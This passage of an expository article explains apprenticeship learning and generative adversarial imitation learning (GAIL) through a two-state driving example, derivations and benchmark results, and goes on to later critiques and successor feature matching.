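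In MWAL, the apprentice computes an optimal policy in every round while the weights change gradually, whereas in IM-REINFORCE the policy changes gradually and the weights are always the worst possible for the current policy.

### Limiting each policy step

Gradients estimated from a few trajectories are noisy. Ho and colleagues warn that IM-REINFORCE can be very slow, or diverge when its steps are reasonably large. Their second algorithm, IM-TRPO, adapts trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method that limits how much each step can change the policy.

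The limit uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. If π₀ is the current policy, TRPO's theory gives

V(π) ≥ V(π₀) + (estimated gain) − C · max over s of KL(π₀(· | s)‖π(· | s)).

The estimated gain assumes that the new policy visits states as often as π₀ does, and C bounds the error from that assumption. The right side equals the true value at π = π₀, so any policy that raises it improves on π₀. C depends on the size of the rewards, and Ho and colleagues assume one bound on that size for the whole class. The same C therefore works for every reward the adversary could choose, and the inequality also holds for the largest shortfall.

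For the ball of weights, the calculation has a simple geometric form. From the trajectories of π₀, the apprentice predicts the feature expectations of a nearby policy π_θ:

μ(π₀) + E[Σₜ γᵗ (π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)/π₀(aₜ | sₜ) − 1) Φ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where Φ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of the features after taking a in s and then following π₀. IM-TRPO chooses θ to bring this prediction as close as possible to the expert's feature expectations. The worst weights change as θ changes, but the algorithm can recompute them from the same trajectories, so it needs no further driving until the step is complete.

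Predictions are less accurate for policies further from the current one. Suppose the apprentice's current policy is to drive fast in Lane with probability 4/5 and always recover. The formula predicts that lowering the probability to 1/2 would give a speed total of 0.92, and the true total is 0.89. For a probability of zero, it predicts 0.22, but the true total is zero because the driver never goes fast.

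Checking the KL divergence in every state is impractical in a large environment. TRPO and IM-TRPO therefore limit its average over the visited states. This works well in practice, but the proof that every step improves the policy no longer applies.

### The loss of the global guarantee

LPAL finds a globally optimal policy, whereas the method of Ho and colleagues guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change in θ can improve. The shortfall is convex in the occupancies, but the occupancies depend nonlinearly on θ, so gradient descent can stop at a policy that is not globally optimal.

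This can happen even in the two-state example. Suppose the designer supplies a single feature equal to one quarter of speed plus three quarters of safety, and the expert is the half-fast driver, who earns 14/9. The apprentice starts out always driving slow, which earns 3/2, and would stay in the ditch if it ever got there. Driving fast slightly more often lowers its value because it sometimes gets stuck, and becoming more likely to recover changes nothing because it never enters the ditch. No small step helps, so it remains 1/18 below the expert. Fast-and-recover, which LPAL finds immediately, earns 8/5, more than the expert, but the apprentice can reach it only by changing both habits at once.

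The apprentice no longer has a guarantee in advance that its final policy will meet the requirement, but it can still detect a failure by estimating δ for that policy. Apart from sampling error, a value of zero or less proves that the policy meets the requirement.

Ho and colleagues argue that the older methods have a worse problem in large environments, since they may not guarantee even a local optimum when the planning in each round is inexact. This objection is less serious for MWAL because Syed and Schapire's bound allows for a planning error of known size. In practice, however, researchers usually can't bound the planning error of a neural network.

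All of this still depends on the designer's features. At the end of their paper, Ho and colleagues suggest using a much larger reward class that could distinguish any two patterns of states and actions, which would make exact imitation possible. They compare such a reward to the adversary in a generative adversarial network. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced these networks in 2014 to generate realistic images, training one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones.

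### Penalising rewards instead of forbidding them

A reward class divides rewards into permitted and forbidden ones. Ho and Ermon replace the class with a regulariser ψ, a convex function that assigns a penalty to every reward function. If the penalty is infinite, the adversary can never use that reward.

They also add the policy's causal entropy,

H(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (−log π(aₜ | sₜ))],

which measures how unpredictable its actions are. A policy that takes a single action in each state has zero entropy. The half-fast expert adds log 2 at every step in Lane and nothing in Ditch, so its entropy is 16/9 × log 2, or about 1.23.

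With these two additions, Ho and Ermon describe a two-stage procedure. Inverse reinforcement learning first finds a reward function R̃ that minimises

ψ(R) + max over π of [V_R(π) + H(π)] − V_R(π_E).

Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximises V_R̃(π) + H(π). Without the entropy term and the penalty, the first stage is the dual of LPAL.

Their main result, Proposition 3.2, describes the final policy without mentioning R̃. It uses the convex conjugate of ψ, defined for any vector d with one entry per state-action pair as

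ψ*(d) = max over R of [Σ R(s, a) d(s, a) − ψ(R)].

The proposition states that the two-stage procedure produces the policy that minimises

ψ*(x_E − x) − H(π),

where x is the occupancy measure of π. Since Σ R(x_E − x) is the apprentice's shortfall under R, the first term is its largest shortfall after the adversary has paid the penalty for the reward it chose. An apprentice that only wants the policy can minimise this expression directly and skip the inverse reinforcement learning.

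### The saddle-point proof

The proof treats both procedures as ways of solving one zero-sum game. The apprentice chooses an occupancy measure x to minimise

L(x, R) = Σ R(s, a)(x_E(s, a) − x(s, a)) − ψ(R) − H(x),

and the adversary chooses R to maximise it. Theorem 2 of Syed and colleagues lets the apprentice choose x instead of π, because every x that satisfies the Bellman flow constraints belongs to a stationary policy. H(x) is the entropy of that policy.

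L has the shape that the minimax theorem requires. It is concave in R because ψ is convex. It is convex in x because entropy is strictly concave in x: averaging the occupancy measures of two different policies always gives more entropy than averaging their entropies. For example, slow and fast-and-recover each have zero entropy, while the half-fast policy, whose occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs, has 1.23. The permitted values of x also form a bounded convex set. The order of play therefore makes no difference, and

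min over x of max over R of L = max over R of min over x of L.

Let x_A be the solution of the direct problem, so that it minimises max over R of L(x, R). The reward R̃ from the first stage maximises min over x of L(x, R), and these two optimal values are equal. It follows that

max over R of L(x_A, R) = min over x of L(x, R̃) ≤ L(x_A, R̃) ≤ max over R of L(x_A, R).

The first and last expressions are the same, so all the expressions between them are equal too. Hence x_A minimises L(x, R̃) over x. The occupancy measure of the policy from the reinforcement learning stage also minimises L(x, R̃), since −V_R̃(π) − H(π) is the only part of L that depends on x. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, so the two procedures give the same occupancy measure and, by Theorem 2, the same policy in every state it visits.

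Entropy matters in the last step because without it, several policies can be optimal for the learned reward, as happened with LPAL's dual and the half-fast expert. Adding entropy leaves only one optimal occupancy measure for each reward.

### The earlier methods as a special case

Setting ψ(R) to 0 for every reward in a fixed class and to infinity for every other reward restricts the adversary to that class, so ψ*(x_E − x) equals the largest shortfall δ(π). The apprentice then minimises δ(π) − H(π), which is the earlier objective with an entropy term added.

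The entropy term can make the apprentice do worse than the expert. Take the dawdling expert and non-negative weights that sum to 1. The apprentice that minimises δ(π) − H(π) drives fast in Lane about 70 per cent of the time and recovers from the ditch about 58 per cent of the time. Its speed total is 1.14, against the expert's 4/3, so it does worse if only speed matters. Multiplying every reward in the class by a constant makes entropy less important. With a factor of 10, the apprentice's speed total rises to about 1.60, close to that of fast-and-recover. Ho and Ermon recover the original objective by letting the factor grow without limit.

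They think the class itself has a more serious drawback. If no combination of the designer's features explains the expert's behaviour well, the apprentice may beat the expert under every permitted reward and still behave quite differently. That is a failure if the goal is imitation, but Syed and Schapire wanted the apprentice to perform well, so for them behaving differently from a bad expert was an advantage.

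### Why exact matching fails

At the other extreme, a constant ψ penalizes every reward function equally. If the apprentice visits any state-action pair more or less often than the expert, the adversary can put an arbitrarily large reward or penalty on that pair. The conjugate ψ*(x_E − x) is then infinite unless x = x_E, so the apprentice must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Ho and Ermon conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is the dual of an occupancy-matching problem, in which the learned rewards are the dual variables for the matching constraints.

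In the two-stage version, no finite reward reproduces the dawdling expert exactly. A policy that maximises reward plus entropy gives every action a nonzero probability, but the dawdling expert never recovers and never drives slow. The learned rewards would therefore have to grow without limit.

Matching also fails when the apprentice has only recordings. In a large environment the recordings miss most state-action pairs, and an apprentice that matched them exactly could never visit those pairs. In the driving example, the three recordings of the dawdling expert described earlier give estimated occupancies of 7/6 for driving fast and 5/6 for staying in the ditch. The Bellman flow equation for Ditch would require 5/6 to equal ½(½ × 7/6 + 5/6), which is 17/24, so no policy has these occupancies and the matching problem has no solution.

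### From the penalty to a classifier

GAIL needs a regulariser that accepts almost any reward but tolerates small mismatches. Ho and Ermon chose one that, written for rewards, is

ψ(R) = Σ x_E(s, a) [R(s, a) − log(1 − e^(−R(s, a)))]

when R is positive everywhere, and infinity otherwise. The term in brackets is smallest at R = log 2, about 0.69. It rises without limit as R approaches zero and grows roughly in proportion to R when R is large. Only pairs that the expert visits contribute to the sum, so the penalty adapts to the demonstrations.

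This formula turns the adversary into a classifier. Putting it into the definition of the conjugate cancels the terms in x_E R and leaves

ψ*(x_E − x) = max over R > 0 of Σ [−x(s, a) R(s, a) + x_E(s, a) log(1 − e^(−R(s, a)))].

Now write D(s, a) = e^(−R(s, a)), which lies between 0 and 1 because R is positive. The expression becomes

ψ*(x_E − x) = max over D of Σ [x(s, a) log D(s, a) + x_E(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a))].

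This is the usual objective for training a binary classifier, where D(s, a) is the estimated probability that the pair (s, a) came from the apprentice. The adversary is now a discriminator, as in a generative adversarial network. The reward for a pair is −log D(s, a), which is high when the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert is high.

For each pair, the best D balances x/D against x_E/(1 − D), so

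D(s, a) = x(s, a) / (x(s, a) + x_E(s, a)) and R(s, a) = log(1 + x_E(s, a)/x(s, a)).

The apprentice earns most where it goes too rarely compared with the expert. Substituting the best D back into the objective gives a constant plus

Σ x log(x/m) + Σ x_E log(x_E/m), where m = (x + x_E)/2.

After rescaling, this is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average of two probability distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are equal and log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. Unlike exact matching, it gives every policy a finite score. No policy can match the three recordings, but the divergence is smallest at fast-and-stay, the dawdling expert's true policy.

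GAIL therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures, minus λ times the entropy, where the designer chooses λ ≥ 0. Ho and Ermon also prove that other common classification losses lead to other divergences in the same way.

A small divergence limits the difference in value even for rewards outside a list chosen in advance. If J is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's and the apprentice's distributions, their total variation distance is at most √(2J). For any reward between 0 and 1, the apprentice's value is then within √(2J)/(1 − γ) of the expert's.

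### The GAIL algorithm

The formula for the best D requires both occupancy measures, which a learner in a large environment does not have. Ho and Ermon therefore train one neural network to approximate D and use a second as the policy. The algorithm takes as input the expert's recorded state-action pairs and random starting parameters for both networks. Each iteration then runs as follows.

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it produces.
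2. Change the classifier's parameters by one gradient step, so as to increase the average of log D over the apprentice's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D) over the expert's pairs.
3. Give each of the apprentice's pairs the reward −log D(s, a), using the updated classifier.
4. Take one TRPO step on the policy to increase its discounted reward plus λ times its entropy.

The classifier's step uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter. The entropy term acts like an extra reward of −λ log π(a | s), which is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their nine tasks.

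The policy step is almost unchanged from the earlier work of Ho and colleagues. The adversary's step changed more, because there is no formula for the best neural-network classifier. In IM-REINFORCE the adversary chose the worst reward for the current policy at every iteration, whereas in GAIL it takes only one step towards that reward.

The final classifier carries little information about what the expert wants. If training succeeds completely, the apprentice visits every state-action pair as often as the expert does, and the best classifier outputs 1/2 for all pairs. The reward is then log 2 everywhere, which favours no policy over another. The classifier provides useful rewards only during training, while the apprentice and the expert still differ.

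### The imitator and the distinguisher

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already interpreted Abbeel and Ng's method as a contest of this kind in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from his AI control blog on Arbital. In each round, the max-margin step finds a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far, and reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that this classifier will label as the expert. On this reading, Abbeel and Ng's reward function is the classifier.

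Christiano's companion post on Arbital, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, presents his training proposal as an extension of either generative adversarial networks or Abbeel and Ng's scheme. Taylor (2016) dates the post to 19 September 2015, the year before GAIL. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, also on Arbital, Christiano wrote that he would like to see neural networks used instead of the support vector machine, and that he knew of no such work.

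The comparison led Christiano to a criticism that also applies to GAIL. According to Arbital, the 2004 method reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. In his example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the apprentice cannot learn to do. The classifier may learn to identify human players by the stars they collect. An apprentice trained to collect stars may then get a very low score, even if it could have scored as well as the person. He suggests that the person inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars, so that the demonstration contains only what the apprentice can copy. GAIL has no such step, and its classifier can detect quirks that no linear combination of features would reveal.

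A weak classifier causes the opposite problem. Taylor considers a system that learns to answer questions by producing answers that a classifier can't distinguish from a human's. If the classifier can distinguish them by grammar but not by content, the system learns only to write grammatical answers. The choice of classifier therefore determines what the apprentice has to copy, much as the choice of features did.

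### What GAIL inherits and what it gives up

GAIL keeps the zero-sum game between a policy and a reward. It still describes a policy by its occupancy measure, and its proof uses Theorem 2 of Syed and colleagues to recover a policy from its occupancy measure. But it drops the restriction that allowed an apprentice to improve on a bad expert.

Suppose GAIL's apprentice has learned fast-and-recover from the dawdling expert's demonstrations. The best classifier gives driving fast in Lane a reward of log(11/6), about 0.61. It gives recovering from the ditch zero reward, because the expert never does it. The reward for staying in the ditch can be arbitrarily large, because the expert does it and the apprentice does not. The next training step therefore pushes the apprentice towards staying in the ditch. With λ = 0, the divergence is smallest only when the apprentice copies the dawdling expert exactly.

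MWAL and LPAL require the designer to specify that features such as speed and safety are good. GAIL has no features, so the designer cannot specify this. The condition that rewards must be positive does not provide the same information, because adding the same constant to every reward can make them all positive without changing which policies are best. GAIL's guarantee is also two-sided, meaning that the apprentice's value stays close to the expert's under any bounded reward, and it does not include the term v*.

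Switching to GAIL gives up a real advantage when the designer has a short list of relevant features and knows their correct signs, especially if the expert is poor. The designer loses very little if the expert is skilled and the relevant features are unknown, because a guarantee over the wrong reward class is useless.

### Where the theory stops applying

The saddle-point proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, an apprentice that can choose any occupancy measure, and an adversary that can choose any reward. Neural networks break these assumptions. The occupancy measures of the policies a network can represent do not generally form a convex set, and the classifier's objective is not concave in its parameters. The order of play may therefore matter, and gradient steps may not lead to a saddle point.

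Finite data cause a second difficulty. In a continuous environment, the apprentice will almost never reach exactly the same state as one in the recordings. A classifier flexible enough to memorise the recordings could therefore separate them from the apprentice's behaviour under any policy. The estimated divergence would stay at its maximum, and no policy would look better than another. GAIL works only if the classifier gives similar scores to similar situations. This depends on the network and its training, and the derivation does not cover it.

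The alternating steps can fail to converge even in well-behaved games. Suppose one player chooses a number u to minimise the product uv, and the other chooses v to maximise it. The solution is u = v = 0. If the players take turns making small gradient steps from any other starting point, they circle the solution and never reach it. Arbital likewise warns that a distinguisher trained only against the imitator's current strategy could cycle indefinitely, and suggests multiplicative weights as a remedy. MWAL avoids this cycling because it returns a mixture of the policies from all its rounds, whereas GAIL's algorithm does no averaging and keeps only the latest policy.

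## How the methods performed at scale, and why

Ho and colleagues compared IM-REINFORCE with LPAL on 64 by 64 gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's to see how much it matters in practice that IM-REINFORCE lacks LPAL's global guarantee. Both methods used the same 64 region features, with non-negative weights summing to 1, so they were solving the same game. IM-REINFORCE reached at least 98 per cent of LPAL's performance regardless of the amount of expert data. On a grid with 65,536 states, IM-REINFORCE took about 4 minutes. LPAL took 10 minutes on average, and its running time varied widely between experts.

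This was an easy test for a gradient method. IM-REINFORCE had a separate parameter for every state-action pair and used value iteration to compute its gradients exactly, so its results were not affected by sampling noise or the limits of a neural network.

In a second test, the agent moves in a plane among coloured targets, catching some and avoiding others, and each of its sensors reports five numbers about the nearest target. With 5, 10 or 20 sensors, the policy network receives 27, 52 or 102 inputs. The true reward was a weighted sum of features for control effort and contact with targets, and the apprentice received exactly those features. From 25 demonstrations, IM-TRPO imitated the expert almost perfectly at all three sizes. IM-REINFORCE learned far more slowly from the same features and data, which shows the value of limiting each policy step, as TRPO does. Finding the worst-case reward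 took almost no extra time, since iterations of IM-TRPO and ordinary TRPO both lasted 8 to 9 seconds.

The largest test was a highway simulator with human demonstrations in three styles. The policy's 610 inputs were rangefinder readings and the car's own motion over five time steps. The designers supplied reward features that were quadratic functions of quantities relevant to driving. Ho and colleagues compared IM-TRPO with CIOC, a 2012 inverse reinforcement learning method by Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun. CIOC had the full state of the road and an exact model of the dynamics.

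| Measure | Style | Human | CIOC | IM-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | Aggressive | 158.2 | 158.1 | 147.8 |
| Average speed (km/h) | Evasive | 149.5 | 150.1 | 110.4 |
| Average speed (km/h) | Tailgater | 115.3 | 97.5 | 97.6 |
| Time behind other cars (s) | Aggressive | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Time behind other cars (s) | Evasive | 4.5 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Time behind other cars (s) | Tailgater | 99.5 | 111.0 | 71.4 |
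| Time in front of other cars (s) | Aggressive | 16.7 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| Time in front of other cars (s) | Evasive | 2.8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Time in front of other cars (s) | Tailgater | 7.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

Ho and colleagues judged that the learned driving resembled the demonstrations qualitatively and quantitatively. The styles are recognisable, since only the tailgater spends long behind other cars. The numbers match only loosely, however. The evasive apprentice drives 26 per cent slower than the human, and the aggressive one spends little more than half as long as the human in front of other cars. Some of this gap may come from the apprentice's sensors, which cover less of the road than was available to CIOC.

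### GAIL's nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three classic control problems and six simulated robots. The classic problems were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (acrobot), and driving an underpowered car up a hill (mountain car). The robots ranged from Reacher, an arm that moves its tip to a target, to Humanoid, which has 376 inputs and 17 continuous actions. Ho and Ermon used TRPO to train the experts on each task's true reward, then recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each.

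Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with behavioural cloning, feature expectation matching (FEM) and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL). FEM and GTAL both used the policy-gradient method of Ho and colleagues rather than the original algorithms of 2004 and 2007. FEM used Abbeel and Ng's reward class, and GTAL used Syed and Schapire's. All the policies were neural networks of the same size. GAIL, FEM and GTAL had the same amount of interaction with the environment on each task, from 1.5 million state-action pairs on the classic tasks to 75 million on Humanoid.

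The table gives average scores under the true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1 | −200.0 | −98.8 | −136.8 | −101.0 | −115.5 | −101.6 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
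| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | – | – | −67.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | – | – | −8.3 |

The linear classes did well on the classic tasks. FEM scored slightly higher than GAIL on mountain car with three of the four dataset sizes, although Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the other methods on these tasks. The differences in score are much smaller than the spread between episodes. FEM also matched the expert on Hopper, a one-legged robot, from only four trajectories.

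On Ant, a four-legged robot, both linear methods did far worse than choosing actions at random. On Humanoid, they scored between 5,000 and 5,500 however many demonstrations they had, while GAIL scored slightly above the expert's average.

Behavioural cloning outperformed GAIL on Reacher. With four trajectories, GAIL scored below the random policy. Adding a small entropy term raised its score to −32.4, still well below behavioural cloning's. Ho and Ermon report no FEM or GTAL scores for this task.

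On Reacher and the classic tasks, the averages cover seven policies trained from different random starting points. Ho and Ermon mention no such repetition for the other five tasks, so small differences there may be due to chance.

### What could explain the failures

*Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) attributes the weaknesses of classic apprenticeship learning to its restricted reward class, its hand-made features and the computation needed to run reinforcement learning repeatedly. Local optima are another possible cause. The 2016 experiments can rule out some but not all of these explanations for the poor scores on Ant.

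FEM and GTAL improve one policy gradually and never solve a complete planning problem, so repeated planning does not explain their performance. The computation required for repeated planning is a drawback of the projection algorithm and MWAL, but neither 2016 paper timed those two algorithms. The timing comparison used LPAL, which solves one linear program.

A shortage of demonstrations is also an unlikely explanation. More data should reduce the error in the expert's estimated feature expectations, but FEM's score on Ant fell from −2,053 to −5,122 as the number of trajectories rose from 4 to 25.

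Local optima are harder to rule out. In the gridworld test, which isolates their effect, they reduced performance by at most 2 per cent, but that test used exact gradients and no neural network. On Ant, GAIL did well with the same policy network, the same kind of policy step and the same amount of practice, so the network could represent a good policy and TRPO could find one. But FEM uses a different reward class, which changes the objective its policy optimises, so it could still have got stuck in a local optimum where GAIL did not.

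The remaining explanation is that the adversary has only a small set of features. If the true reward depends on something outside that set, an apprentice can match the expert on every feature and still earn much less reward. This cannot happen when the true reward is a linear combination of the features, because equal feature expectations then mean equal value.

If an apprentice matches the expert's features and still scores badly, the true reward must therefore lie outside the assumed reward class. Ho and Ermon could have tested whether this happened on Ant by reporting the final shortfall δ alongside the score. A δ near zero would have suggested missing features, and a large δ would have suggested failed optimisation. They report only the true scores and do not list the features they gave FEM and GTAL, so their experiment shows that changing the adversary helped but not why.

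A linear adversary also compares only averages. Suppose one driver always travels at half speed and another spends half the time at full speed and half at a standstill. If the speed feature runs from 0 to 1, both average 1/2, so a linear adversary can't distinguish them by speed. But the average of the squared feature is 1/4 for the first driver and 1/2 for the second. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a quadratic classifier, which also compares squares and products of pairs of features. It can detect more than a linear adversary, but still uses only features that the designer selected.

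### A bonus for staying upright

GAIL had another advantage on Ant and Humanoid that has little to do with imitation. Its reward, −log D, is always positive, so the apprentice collects more reward in longer episodes. On these two tasks, and on Hopper and Walker, the episode ends early if the robot falls over, so a policy collects more reward by staying upright, whatever else it does. The linear classes have no such bonus, and when their rewards are negative, the apprentice has an incentive to end the episode.

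Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices, including the formula that turns the classifier's output into a reward. GAIL's formula did much better than the alternatives in the tasks where episodes can end early. The advantage disappeared when they added an absorbing state, an artificial state in which a finished episode continues, so that the apprentice no longer gains by postponing the end. They concluded that the bias in the reward had driven much of the learning.

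The bonus cannot explain all of GAIL's lead, because GAIL also led on HalfCheetah, which is not one of the tasks where Orsini and colleagues found this problem. In that task, which involves a two-legged running robot, GAIL scored 4,516 with four trajectories, close to the expert's 4,463, while FEM scored 734 and GTAL 1,008.

### When the true reward is not on the list

The driving example shows how a missing feature can make the apprentice do worse than the expert. Suppose only safety matters, but the designer lists only speed as a feature, and the demonstrations come from the half-fast expert. LPAL then returns fast-and-recover, the policy with the highest speed total. That total is 8/5, so the apprentice appears to beat the expert by 32/45. But its safety total is also 8/5, which is 8/45 below the expert's 16/9.

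Feature matching can do even more harm here. The apprentice only has to reach the expert's speed total of 8/9, which it can do by driving fast in Lane with probability 4/7 and staying in the ditch once it gets there. Its safety total is then 14/9, the lowest of any policy with that speed total. The shortfall δ is zero, so neither the adversary nor the stopping rule detects a problem, and more demonstrations would not help.

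Syed and Schapire's allowance for errors in the reward covers this case but is too large to be useful. Driving slowly in Lane earns 1 for safety and 0 for speed, so the error ε_R is 1 and the guarantee weakens by 2ε_R/(1 − γ) = 4. No two policies' safety totals differ by more than 2/3, so every policy satisfies the weakened guarantee. In practice, the designer would not know ε_R, because computing it requires the true reward.

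### Where designers' knowledge helps

Ho and Ermon credit inverse reinforcement learning with successes outside these benchmarks, including predicting taxi drivers' behaviour and planning footsteps for four-legged robots. In such problems a designer can plausibly list much of what matters, such as the length of a road or the slope of the ground. Ho and Ermon's earlier work with Gupta also had good results in a test where the designers knew the right features, and increasing the policy's inputs from 27 to 102 made little difference there. A policy can therefore take in hundreds of sensor readings while its reward depends on only a few features.

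Designers have also added such knowledge back to GAIL. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained GAIL on NGSIM, a dataset of real highway traffic, and found that its generality made driving-specific knowledge hard to include. Their variant, Reward Augmented Imitation Learning, modifies the classifier's reward with a signal the designer specifies. This restores some of the designer's control over what the apprentice learns, but the designer must again decide by hand which behaviour to encourage or penalise.

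### The difficulty of training an adversary

GAIL requires training a classifier alongside the policy instead of choosing features. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) automatically tuned a range of imitation algorithms under the same conditions. They described GAIL as difficult to apply, partly because adversarial training is unstable, and mainly recommended considering methods without an adversary.

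The much larger study by Orsini and colleagues shows how sensitive adversarial methods are to details. Rescaling the inputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 could help or hurt, depending on the task, and often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a technique to restrain the classifier's network, the best learning rate for the classifier was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. A classifier that learns too quickly can separate the apprentice from the expert too well for its reward to be useful.

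Tuning solved much of this on the easier tasks. With well-chosen settings, Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant without adding any restraint on the classifier. On harder tasks, adding one helped. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the classifier's output can change with its input, worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, were often about as good.

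GAIL needed about as much practice as TRPO had needed to train the experts from their true rewards, so Ho and Ermon suggested speeding it up by starting from a behavioural clone. Orsini and colleagues tried this and found very little benefit. The policy started well but deteriorated quickly because the untrained classifier gave it poor rewards. Algorithms that reuse old experience, instead of discarding it after each update as TRPO does, reduced the practice needed much more.

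Human demonstrations caused further trouble. Most imitation experiments use a trained agent as the expert, but Orsini and colleagues also used recordings of people controlling a simulated hand to open a door and hammer a nail. The people sometimes paused and took varying amounts of time to finish, whereas every episode for the apprentice lasted 200 steps, so an exact match may have been impossible. Smaller classifiers with lower learning rates worked better with these recordings, which suggests that the classifier was learning people's idiosyncrasies. Hiding the actions from the classifier also helped. These results come from only two tasks, but they cast doubt on conclusions drawn entirely from artificial experts, including those in the GAIL paper.

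Stable training does not guarantee a good policy either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a ball game played with pegs, the apprentice played poorly even though GAIL's classifier did little better than guessing at telling it from the expert. The classifier's loss settled at about 0.68, where guessing would give log 2, or about 0.69, and its accuracy was 55 to 60 per cent. When the researchers varied only the distance between the peg and the ball, the classifier consistently rated closer positions as more like the expert's. It had therefore picked up a feature that the designers had included in the expert's own reward. However, the apprentice's actions were on a much larger scale than the expert's, so the classifier may have told them apart mainly by the size of their movements.

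Removing the trained adversary doesn't necessarily make learning reliable. IQ-Learn, a 2021 method, learns the expert's value function directly instead of training an adversary. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that IQ-Learn failed to beat behavioural cloning on three of four robot tasks, while a new adversarial method called DAIL beat both on all four.

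### Learning the features instead

Another response to missing features is to keep the linear reward class and learn its features from experience. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, return to the goal of 2004, which was to match the expert's feature expectations. Their method, SFM, has no classifier. It calculates the weights directly as

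w = μ̂_E − μ̂(π),

the same direction that the projection algorithm and IM-REINFORCE use. Jain and colleagues call the method non-adversarial. The weights are still the worst ones for the current policy, but a formula supplies them, so there is no second network whose training can go wrong.

SFM trains a neural network to predict the policy's successor features ψ(s, a), the expected discounted feature totals that follow an action. IM-TRPO estimates these totals from complete trajectories. Each iteration of SFM has five steps.

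1. Run the current policy and store the transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Move the network's prediction ψ(s, a) towards φ(s) + γψ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would choose there.
3. Use the predictions to estimate the policy's feature expectations, and recompute w.
4. Change the policy so that it chooses actions with a higher w · ψ(s, a).
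5. Update the features φ.

Step 3 can use transitions from old policies because of the Bellman flow constraints. Let f(s) be the average of ψ(s, a) over the current policy's actions in s. If we multiply each flow constraint by f(s) and add them up, we get

Σ x(s, a) [f(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) f(s′)] = Σ α(s) f(s),

where the inner sum on the left runs over next states s′. The right side is the current policy's feature expectations, μ(π). The left side can use the occupancy measure x of any policy, since they all satisfy the constraints. For example, the safety part of f for fast-and-recover is 8/5 in Lane and 4/5 in Ditch. A recording of the slow driver contains only transitions from Lane to Lane, so the term in brackets is always 8/5 − ½ × 8/5 = 4/5. The slow driver's occupancies sum to 2, which gives 8/5, the correct safety total for fast-and-recover. The calculation depends on accurate predictions,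 and the network could not learn the value for Ditch from this recording alone.

Jain and colleagues compared several ways of learning φ, and a forward dynamics model worked best. In this model, φ(s) compresses the state into a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts the next state from those numbers and the action. This encourages φ to keep information about how the environment changes. Because φ depends only on the state, the apprentice does not need the expert's actions and could in principle learn from video or motion capture.

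The main experiment used ten simulated walking and running tasks, with one expert demonstration per task and ten training runs per method. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, so no method could benefit from a survival bonus. Three of the comparison methods, OPOLO, MM and GAIfO, were adversarial methods that also learned without the expert's actions. Behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn used the actions.

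| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | OPOLO | MM | GAIfO | SFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 77 | 1 | 748 | 782 | 777 | 649 |
| Quadruped run | 52 | 175 | 292 | 434 | 289 | 672 |
| Walker walk | 35 | 25 | 739 | 725 | 793 | 917 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 139 | 122 | 613 | 624 | 676 | 810 |

SFM had the highest average on six of the ten tasks but was clearly behind all three adversarial methods on Cheetah run. After rescaling the scores to account for random and expert performance, Jain and colleagues put its overall advantage at 16 per cent.

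SFM was also less sensitive to the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. When TD3 replaced TD7, the stronger algorithm used in the main comparison, SFM's average over the ten tasks fell only from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562 and MM's from 624 to 420. But Jain and colleagues implemented GAIfO and MM themselves, and careful tuning can make a large difference to adversarial methods.

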